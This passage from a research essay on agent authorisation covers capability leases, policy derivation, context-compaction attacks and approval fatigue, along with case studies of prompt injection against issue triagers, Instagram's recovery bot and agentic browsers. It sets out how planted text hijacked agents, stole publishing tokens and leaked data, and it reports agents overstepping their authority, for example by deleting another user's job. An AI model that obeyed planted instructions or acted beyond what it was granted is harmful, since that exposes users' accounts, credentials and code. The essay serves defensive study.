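| Tool description | How to call the tool and which credentials it uses | The format for creating an issue |
| Data found during the task | Observed values | The contents of the tables |

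A model reads all this and proposes a lease, a short-lived permission for one operation. The lease lists the target, the arguments, the number of uses, the expiry time and how far the agent may delegate it. A fixed checker then approves the lease only if the repository's name matches words in the user's request and the lease allows nothing beyond what the user authorised. The lease expires once the agent has created the issue.

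Suppose one PDF contains hidden text telling the agent to create the issue in attacker/repo. The model may follow the instruction and propose a lease for that repository, but the checker refuses because the user's request doesn't contain that name. It refuses for the same reason if the agent mistakes a table heading for the repository's name. PDF text can still end up in the body of the issue, where the user expects it.

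This is close to Hardy's remedy for the compiler, because the person who grants the authority also names the target. It also answers the circularity objection, because an attacker who fully controls the model can only make proposals. But IntentCap takes the user's authority from structured parts of the message, such as selected files and named destinations. If a user asks for an issue "in the usual place", the message doesn't name a destination, so the checker has nothing to compare the model's proposal with.

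Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and the checker allowed no unsafe action. It also allowed all 3,813 legitimate actions in a simulated customer-service test. When they treated all sources as one trusted context, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. Merging only two sources caused 1,662 to 1,928 wrong approvals, depending on the pair.

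Some of that damage was inevitable because the checker works by comparing sources. The result still shows that each boundary between sources blocks attacks that the others miss. Replaying recorded events tests whether the checker applies its rules correctly, but it doesn't test whether an attacker could get hostile text labelled as the user's. Zheng and colleagues leave for future work adaptive attacks on the labels and leases, the success rate of complete attacks, and the delay the checks add.

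### Requests that leave something open

Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much the user specifies. The user may name the action and every detail, name the action but leave the details to a document ("pay the attached bill"), or name no action and tell the agent to do what the document says. Attacks succeeded much more often against the last kind. Vague wording also causes problems without an attacker. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes FORTIS, a test in which ten frontier models often used more authority than a task needed, especially when the request was incomplete.

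The two attacks that got past LLMbda's labels also relied on a request to follow a file's instructions. For such a request, Progent asks someone to approve the tools the instructions require, while IntentCap would refuse any destination that appeared only in the file.

A similar difficulty arises when the user names something loosely and the agent looks it up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it might have been someone else's.

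Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is meant to block such actions. A model judge reviews risky actions in place of the user, and its verdict serves as the permission. To protect the judge from injection, Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls, not the results that tools return. The judge therefore cannot tell whether the agent took a job number from a real list or made it up.

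Recruiters would often run into this problem. If a recruiter asks an assistant to invite Maria Silva, the assistant has to find her record. Code could check that the record has the right name, but applicants type their own names, and another applicant might have entered the same one. The recruiter could avoid the problem by clicking on the right record, much as a user picks a file from a dialog box in a capability system.

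Pasted text is harder to classify because the user sent it but may not have written it. IntentCap treats a pasted document as ambiguous and doesn't let it determine destinations or approvals, so the assistant may refuse to use a list of email addresses that a recruiter pastes in from a colleague. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) treats everything in the user's message as the user's own, so if a recruiter pastes in a cover letter, any instruction in it has the recruiter's authority.

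### Permissions after a conversation is compressed

Untrusted text can also gain the user's authority after the user has sent a clear request. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read at once, the agent's software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Fei and colleagues studied this in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They recorded 1,108 automatic summaries, and the software inserted every one as a message from the user. Progent infers the user's intent from the latest user message, so it would treat the summary as the user's own words.

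Suppose a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. One transaction contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because answering a question about spending doesn't require one. The software then compresses the conversation into a summary that lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. On the next request, Progent derives a new policy from the summary, and the only payment that policy allows is the one to the attacker.

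Progent's designers avoid this by deriving the policy once, at the start of a session. But in tests by Fei and colleagues, an agent with a fixed policy completed the user's second task in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request.

Recent models are good at flagging planted instructions when they summarise. In 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address, the summarising model marked it as suspicious. Models handle false information less reliably. In one test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice was forged and stated a different account number, but gave no instructions. After the model had summarised this exchange, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed a payment to the forged account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model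 and 59% with a newer one, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it. When Fei and colleagues let an agent act on the summary-based policies, it paid the forged account in 33 of 80 sessions.

Losing information can also be dangerous. In 78 of 410 banking cases where the summary dropped the attacker's account number, the new policy still allowed the attacker's payment, typically because it set no limit on the recipient.

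Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries cannot fully solve this. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a system allows an action using a value from a genuine record, and $p_A$ the probability that it does so when an attacker wrote the record. For any system that sees only the text, and not who wrote it:

$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

$P_L$ and $P_A$ are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. Their total variation distance, TV, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. An attacker who copies the landlord's style perfectly reduces TV to 0, so the system must accept forged notices as often as genuine ones. A planted instruction is easier to catch because genuine records rarely contain one.

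Their remedy is to have the agent and the policy-writer read different text. Software attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and copies the messages word for word when it compresses the conversation. A gate checks that all the user messages are present, unaltered and in order, then passes only those messages to the model that writes the policy. If a check fails, the policy allows nothing. The table shows the results for 40 attacked sessions.

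| Policy based on | Agent reads | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| Latest request, no compression | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

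The gate preserves the user's instructions but cannot fill gaps in them. When its policies still permitted an attacker's action, the user's request had not specified the recipient.

Fei and colleagues replayed benchmark sessions and attached Progent themselves, so these figures do not measure how often Claude Code or Codex lets such payments through. OpenAI had already changed Codex in October 2026 so that its permission reviewer attributes summaries to the assistant. When Fei and colleagues tampered with saved summaries, a Codex version from before the change approved 5 of 33 malicious calls, and a later version approved none. Their imitation of OpenAI's filter still failed when an attacker could replay messages through files the agent could edit.

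### Refusals, approvals and tired users

FIDES completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, but Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair. In practice, an agent without such controls asks a person before each consequential action, and earlier studies counted its tasks as complete without counting the approvals. They propose measuring how many tasks an agent completes without any approvals. With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent, which had to ask every time, completed 24.3%. Adding provenance labels, so that it asked only when an action broke a rule, raised this to 35.5%. FIDES reached 50.1%, and Prudentia, which plans around the rules, reached 59.1%. Total approvals fell from 48.2 for the ordinary agent to about 17 for Prudentia.

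The main drawback of asking users for approval is that they stop reading the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests. They caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

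Anthropic had an interest in defending the product decision these figures support, and the testers were not protecting their own files. Still, a catch rate this low undermines any design that relies on a person to refuse bad requests, including the Progent setup in which a careful reviewer brought the attack rate to zero. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that in 80 of them, users had come to approve requests automatically, often because they faced hundreds of prompts per session.

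Auto mode sometimes misjudges what the user meant. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. In one case, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the shared version history.

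Setting rules in advance might reduce fatigue. Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) with 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action, some relied on a model reviewer, and some set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

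The people who set rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked about each action, and 14.5 points lower than the model reviewer's. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 at the time, so reducing the number of prompts is not enough to prevent such actions.

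People may pay more attention when they approve a whole plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users must reject some plans for their quality rather than their safety, but the rejections still show that users read the plans. This supports showing the user one readable policy at the start. An employer can also avoid many prompts by confining the agent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% drop in Claude Code's prompts when it automatically approves actions inside a sandbox.

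### What an agent can do under each setting

Product settings also state permissions in ordinary language, and names such as "plan" and "full access" can mislead. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading stored passwords. For each setting of three coding agents, it identifies which outcomes were possible and the smallest group of participants, human or model, that could cause each one. The table leaves out Gemini CLI's optional model reviewer.

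| Agent and setting | Possible outcomes, of 599 | Outcomes the agent can bring about alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks the user or a model reviewer | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, build or plan | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, edits approved automatically | 552 | 170 |
| Gemini CLI, everything approved automatically | 552 | 545 |
| Gemini CLI, plan | 76 | 69 |

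Giving Codex full access makes only two more outcomes possible, but the agent no longer needs approval for 279 others. OpenCode's "plan" setting restricts the agent's usual way of editing files but rules out no outcomes, because the agent can make the same changes by running commands. Gemini CLI's "plan" setting blocks commands altogether and rules out most outcomes.

These counts measure what a setting permits, not how often an agent does harm. They also treat a required approver as a full participant, even one who approves nearly everything. If users behave like Anthropic's testers, the 473 outcomes that need a person's consent under Gemini CLI's default setting have less protection than the table suggests.

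### Counting both kinds of mistake

*SudoBench* (2026) tests models on matched pairs of requests, one they should carry out and one they should refuse, to count wrongful refusals as well as successful attacks. The two requests look identical unless the model knows who is asking and what they may do. Showing models the relevant permissions raised the share of confused-deputy pairs they handled correctly from 4.9% to 51.8%. With full information, they refused 91.8% of the unauthorised requests but carried out only 53.8% of the authorised ones. Some failures came from a limit of five turns, but models also misread the permissions list and claimed an entry was missing.

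A test of whether ordinary language can yield safe permissions should use pairs like these, with requests that real users wrote before anyone designed the policies. Researchers could give the same requests to hand-written templates, a policy-writing model like Progent's and a checker like IntentCap's. Attackers would adapt to each system, and some sessions would be long enough to force a compression. Real users would handle the approvals, because assuming perfect reviewers would leave out much of the problem. Surapani and colleagues list other burdens to report, including delays and the work of writing the policies.

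Deriving permissions from ordinary language would be a solved problem for practical purposes if one system let through almost no attacks and completed nearly all authorised tasks with few approvals. But if every system had to either refuse vague requests or rely on documents to fill in the missing details, users would have to name their targets more precisely or accept the risk.

### The narrower tasks of judges

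Defenders of capabilities can reply that a judge rarely needs permissions derived from ordinary language. A CV screener that runs 10,000 times needs only to read one CV and record one score each time, so an engineer can write its policy once, without a model's help. Surapani and colleagues suggest this template approach.

Kolluri and colleagues' tests on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, support this reply. The agents had two simple jobs, posting a comment and voting for a post, and did not need to read untrusted text to decide what to do next. Prudentia needed no approvals, resisted every attack, and completed at least as many tasks as an ordinary agent, which attackers diverted in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. A CV screener must read untrusted text, but only to choose a score, and its next action is the same whatever the CV contains.

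The reply is weaker for judges whose work is more varied. A judge that reviews software may need to run whatever tests the author supplies, and an assistant that ranks candidates may also handle requests to contact them. An employer could gauge how much this matters by logging recruiters' requests for a month and counting how many fit a short list of templates.

Deriving permissions from ordinary language can fail when a judge reviews another agent's permissions. The judge needs no tools, but it has to interpret what the user's words allowed, and its approval lets the other agent use those permissions. Fei and colleagues tested one such judge, AlignmentCheck, which compares an agent's latest action with the user's request. Before the request was compressed into a summary, AlignmentCheck flagged an attacker's payment in 38 of 40 cases. When it read the summary instead, it allowed the payment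 in 42 of 180 cases where the summary included the attacker's account number, and in 8 of 162 where it did not.

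## Is excess authority what causes harm in deployed systems?

Many model judges work inside build pipelines, the automated systems that test, package and publish software. These pipelines hold passwords and publishing credentials, and on a public project anyone can submit text for the judge to read. Companies and security researchers have documented several failures there in detail, and these cases can help show whether harm comes from judges having too much power or being too easy to fool.

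### Cline's issue triager

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its developers set up Claude as a triager to give a first response to every new issue on the project's GitHub page. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reports that anyone with a GitHub account could start the triager by opening an issue. The triager could run any command on the temporary computer it ran on, edit files and access the web.

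Cline's developers had restricted the permissions of the triager's repository token, and the only credential the triager could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's models. But jobs in the repository shared a cache, and the nightly job that published a test version of Cline reused files from it. Someone who controlled the triager could tamper with those files and so gain the nightly job's publishing credentials, which also worked for ordinary releases.

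Khan planted instructions in an issue title on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed them in every test. However, the same model resisted most single attacks in Gray Swan's tests.

Khan reported the problem on January 1, 2026, and Cline acted only after he published it on February 9. The company then removed the triager, stopped its publishing jobs from using the shared files and replaced its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token. On February 17, someone used the one that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. The version stayed up for about eight hours, and developers downloaded it about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

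OpenClaw is not malicious, and GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) lists the severity as low. A researcher at the security firm Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), also considered the impact low. However, an attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware.

Khan presumes that the intruder got in through the triager, but he could not confirm it. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the incident, the attacker spotted Khan's public test and used it before Khan announced the flaw.

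### Google's issue triagers

Google used Gemini to triage new issues by choosing labels for them in several of its repositories, including the one for its coding agent, Gemini CLI. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how researchers at Pillar Security took control of one of these triagers in a smaller Google repository. That triager posted its own access keys in a public issue, and the researchers blanked the issue before telling Google.

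In the Gemini CLI repository, Google's engineers had withheld the repository token from the triager, noting in the code that the triager ran on untrusted input. But an earlier step had saved a copy of the token on disk, where the triager could read it. The token could start other jobs, and one of those had permission to change Gemini CLI's code. The researchers demonstrated the full takeover on copies of the jobs in their own account. They first loosened the triager's instructions, so the demonstration shows what a fooled triager could do but not how easily an attacker could fool the original.

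Google also had a deterministic gate that could have prevented most of this, a list of the commands that Gemini CLI was allowed to run, which its operator could set. But the triagers ran in a mode that approved every action automatically and ignored the list. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an operator who permitted one harmless command had in effect permitted every command. Google disabled the triager in several repositories a day after the first report, and a week later it released a version that enforces the list.

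In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman had already reported the same general weakness in the Gemini CLI repository, and Google had patched that instance within four days.

### Two judges that refused

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, began attacking public repositories. It tried to manipulate at least two model judges, and both refused.

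The first belongs to Datadog, which makes monitoring software, and decides which team should handle each new issue. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that hackerbot-claw opened two issues telling the triager to relabel other issues, edit a file and name a team of the attacker's choosing. The model, Claude, detected both attempts. Hamsen and colleagues say that even a successful attack could not have reached sensitive secrets or put code into the repository. It could presumably still have sent the issue and the attacker's message to the wrong team.

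The second judge reviewed proposed code changes for the ambient-code project. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) explains that the attacker submitted a change that replaced the project's instructions for Claude, and the pipeline loaded the attacker's version as trusted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed this in both attempts and warned the maintainers. It also recommended requiring a maintainer's approval for any future change to the instruction file.

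The job had permission to write to the repository, but a list of allowed commands limited Claude to reading changes and issues and posting comments. Sharma credits this list as a second layer of protection. The list would have protected the code, but the attacker also wanted Claude to post a false approval. Claude's task required posting comments, so the list allowed it, and only Claude's refusal prevented the false approval.

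Most of hackerbot-claw's other targets were compromised through ordinary programming mistakes that involved no judge. Their pipelines ran code submitted by strangers, or treated the name of a file or branch as a command. Trivy, a popular security scanner, suffered the worst loss. The attacker stole a token and used it to take over the repository and delete years of releases. The attacker also used such a mistake to run code in a different Datadog repository, but the company's rules for all its repositories kept the attacker from reaching the main version of the software. Datadog fixed the mistake the same day.

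Pillar Security called Claude's refusal at ambient-code the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack as it happened. Datadog's triager also refused an attack. These refusals are evidence for detection, since the models resisted better than the code around them, but the evidence comes from only four attempts, most of them crude. Hamsen and colleagues do not rely on refusals. They cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker has a 21.7% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.6 with 100 attempts, and a 58.4% chance against the smaller Haiku 4.5 with only ten.

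### Instagram's recovery assistant

In the case with the most victims, the attackers may not have needed to fool the model. Meta ran an AI-assisted support tool for people who had lost access to their Instagram accounts. According to 404 Media, Meta announced in March 2026 that its AI support would be able to reset passwords. Attackers asked the tool for access to other people's accounts, and it sent reset links to email addresses that did not belong to the owners.

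The campaign lasted nearly seven weeks, according to The Decoder. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general gives May 31 as the date of discovery. Meta counted 20,225 people affected, but SecurityWeek notes that the number may be too high because some may have reset their own passwords. Meta disabled the chatbot, cancelled the links and made affected users choose new passwords.

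TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen using AI support bot* reports that Meta told Maine's attorney general the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code had left the email address unverified. Meta has an interest in blaming a bug rather than its AI, but the missing check explains the losses either way. It also closely matches the accident at Tymshare, since the attacker chose the destination and Meta supplied the authority to send a reset link there.

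### Which defence would have stopped each case

The table gives a judgment about each defence on its own.

| Case | Removing the tool | Deterministic gate | Provenance label | Better detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline's triager | Yes, since sorting issues does not require running commands | Yes, with a short list of safe commands | Yes, if the system refused commands influenced by an issue | Possibly, but Opus 4.5 failed every test |
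| Google's triagers | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, if the software had enforced it | Yes, under the same rule | Possibly, but rewording got past the model's refusals |
| Datadog's triager | Not for a wrong team assignment | Not for a wrong team assignment | Not for a wrong team assignment | Yes, the model refused |
| ambient-code's reviewer | Not for a false approval | Not for a false approval | Only by also blocking honest reviews | Yes, the model refused |
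| Instagram's recovery assistant | Only by ending automatic recovery | Yes, by checking the email address | Only if combined with the same check | Unlikely, if Meta's account is right |

Excess authority explains the damage at Cline and Google well. A triager that only chooses labels doesn't need a tool that runs commands, and without one, the planted text could have done little more than produce a wrong label. Instagram's assistant is different because its purpose was to reset passwords. Its only excess authority was the ability to send a link to any address.

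Yet engineers at Cline and Google had tried to limit the judge's authority, and each missed another way to gain it. Microsoft (2026) found a similar gap in the GitHub version of Claude Code, which many projects use for triage and review. Anthropic had hidden passwords from the commands that Claude runs but not from its file-reading tool. In a lab test, planted text made Claude reveal an API key. Anthropic fixed the gap six days after Microsoft reported it.

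In all these cases, engineers started with a program that had broad access and removed the dangerous parts they could think of. A capability system starts with no access. Hamsen and colleagues publish an example for labelling code changes that comes close to this. The model can read one file, which contains the change's title, and write its answer to another. Ordinary code checks that the answer is one of three categories, and a later step that does not involve the model uses the repository token to apply the label. A title that fools the model can produce only a wrong label.

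Microsoft recommends a simpler test, the "Agents Rule of Two". An agent should do at most two of these three things: read untrusted text, have access to secrets or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with outsiders. A judge has to read untrusted text, so its operator must give up one of the other two. Communication is hard to give up, because a written verdict can carry information out. In another demonstration, reported by SecurityWeek, researchers made a Claude-based security reviewer publish credentials as though they were a security finding. A judge that writes public reviews should therefore have no access to secrets.

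A person can also control whether an AI's proposal takes effect. Microsoft saw an attacker plant a feature request that made an AI triager propose malicious code for a copy of a documentation project. The triager could not add the code itself, so a maintainer or another automated job still had to accept the proposal for the attack to succeed.

### Browsers without isolation

A browser agent can gain a lot of authority that no one explicitly granted it. It runs in a browser where the user is already logged in to email, a bank and social media, and the browser automatically sends the user's login cookies when the agent opens a page on one of those sites. This is ambient authority. The author of a page the agent reads can influence which site it opens next, and therefore where it uses that authority.

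Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* covers attacks on several such browsers, which the security firm does not name because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. Its researchers classify attacks by the boundaries that data crosses:

- Untrusted text enters the agent's conversation.
- Private data from a website enters the conversation.
- Data from the conversation changes something in the user's browser, such as the browsing history or the account the user is logged in to.
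- Data from the conversation leaves in a request to an outside site.

The harm depends on which of these an attacker can combine. With only the first, the researchers made an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Adding the last let them extract the contents of a conversation, and adding private data from websites let them steal information from services the user was logged in to. In one test, when the user asked for a summary, a malicious Instagram message made the agent leak contact names or parts of other messages.

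As a quick fix, Trail of Bits suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser with no logins, so that the agent can't use the user's accounts. For the longer term, the firm proposes extending the same-origin policy, which stops one website's code from reading another website's data. The browser would list every site and file that had entered the conversation. The agent could make requests freely if the list was empty, but could contact only the listed site if there was one entry. It could make no requests if there was more than one, because nobody could tell which source had influenced it.

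This provenance rule would block useful tasks, such as reading a recipe on one site and ordering the ingredients from another. It also would not prevent the false claim about Gagarin or an attack on a judge's verdict, because neither involves a request.

### Chrome's checking model

Google chose a more permissive design for the agent in Chrome. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that an agent should be able to shop for ingredients across sites, for example. A planning model reads web pages and proposes each action. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, compares the action with the user's goal and approves or rejects it. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the page. If the critic rejects an action, the planner can try again, or return control to the user after repeated failures.

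The critic is one of several controls. Another component that never sees web content decides which sites are relevant to the task. In the full design, the agent can only read some of these sites but can also click and type on others. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent can click and type. Ordinary code limits the web addresses the model writes to known public ones, so the model cannot hide private data in them. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site, and the agent is supposed to pause before it makes a purchase or sends a message. A classifier scans each page for injections.

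Parker says that the web cannot poison the critic "directly". The page may still influence the critic indirectly, because the planner has read it and proposes the action that the critic reviews. The critic also has less context, so it could approve an action that suits the user's goal but relies on a false detail from the page. Google Cloud is more confident, saying that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly".

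Google runs automated attacks on Chrome's agent and uses the success rates to guide its engineers, but neither description includes those rates. The closest published results are for the judge in Claude Code's auto mode. Most of that judge's misses came from misjudging consent rather than from attacks, so the results are little evidence of how well Chrome's critic would resist a hostile page.

An employer could use a model like Chrome's critic to approve the emails and invitations that a CV screener proposes. The screener could not work this way, because it has to read the CV.

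### What case reports leave out

Expected harm depends on three quantities. If attackers make $n$ attempts, each with probability $p$ of fooling the judge, and each success causes an average loss $L$, the expected total loss is:

$$E = n\,p\,L$$

Limiting authority reduces $L$, and detection reduces $p$. A case report describes one successful attack that caused a large enough loss for someone to notice, so it reveals little about $n$ or $p$. Public reports therefore make excess authority look like a bigger part of the problem than it may be. Stolen credentials leave evidence, and security firms, some of which sell products for securing pipelines, have good reason to look for it. An undeserved score usually leaves no evidence. Hidden prompts in peer review were discovered largely because the papers were public.

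Datadog, for example, uses a model judge called BewAIre to classify proposed code changes as harmless or malicious, and it flagged hackerbot-claw's first attempt within seconds. If an attacker got BewAIre to classify a malicious change as harmless, it would not raise an alert, and the security team might never hear of the change.

Prevented failures also mostly go unreported. An operator who never gave a triager a command tool has no incident to report, and few companies publish the attacks their models refuse. Even serious breaches can go unnoticed for weeks, as one did at Instagram.

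No one knows how many judges run without trouble. Hamsen and colleagues counted more than 10,000 public workflows that use Claude Code's GitHub tool, and Daelman found vulnerable pipelines at at least five Fortune 500 companies. These numbers measure exposure, not attacks. The AI Incident Database has an entry for public reports about Cline, but a failure rate can't be calculated from incidents alone. More incidents seem likely, since Mellafe Zuvic found that three popular toolkits don't check the values in a proposed call by default.

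### Data that would settle the question

Operators would need to record every judgment, not just the failures. Each record should include the model, the tools and credentials it could reach, any attack someone later found in the text, whether the model followed it, any action a gate blocked, and any loss. People would then have to recheck a random sample of verdicts, including ones that raised no alarm, to estimate how often an attack changed a verdict without anyone noticing.

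The most useful comparisons would come from operators who change one thing at a time. The change in losses would show the effect of detection if a company switched to a more resistant model with the same permissions, and the effect of limiting authority if it kept the model but removed tools. Datadog receives nearly 10,000 proposed code changes a week, so a few companies of that size could quickly gather a large sample of judgments, though successful attacks might still be rare.

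Excess authority would be the main cause of harm if losses fell sharply whenever operators removed tools and the rechecked verdicts were mostly sound. If judges without tools turned out to have approved many malicious changes or promoted many undeserving applicants, the main cause would be that judges are too easy to fool, and the incidents known so far would be misleading.
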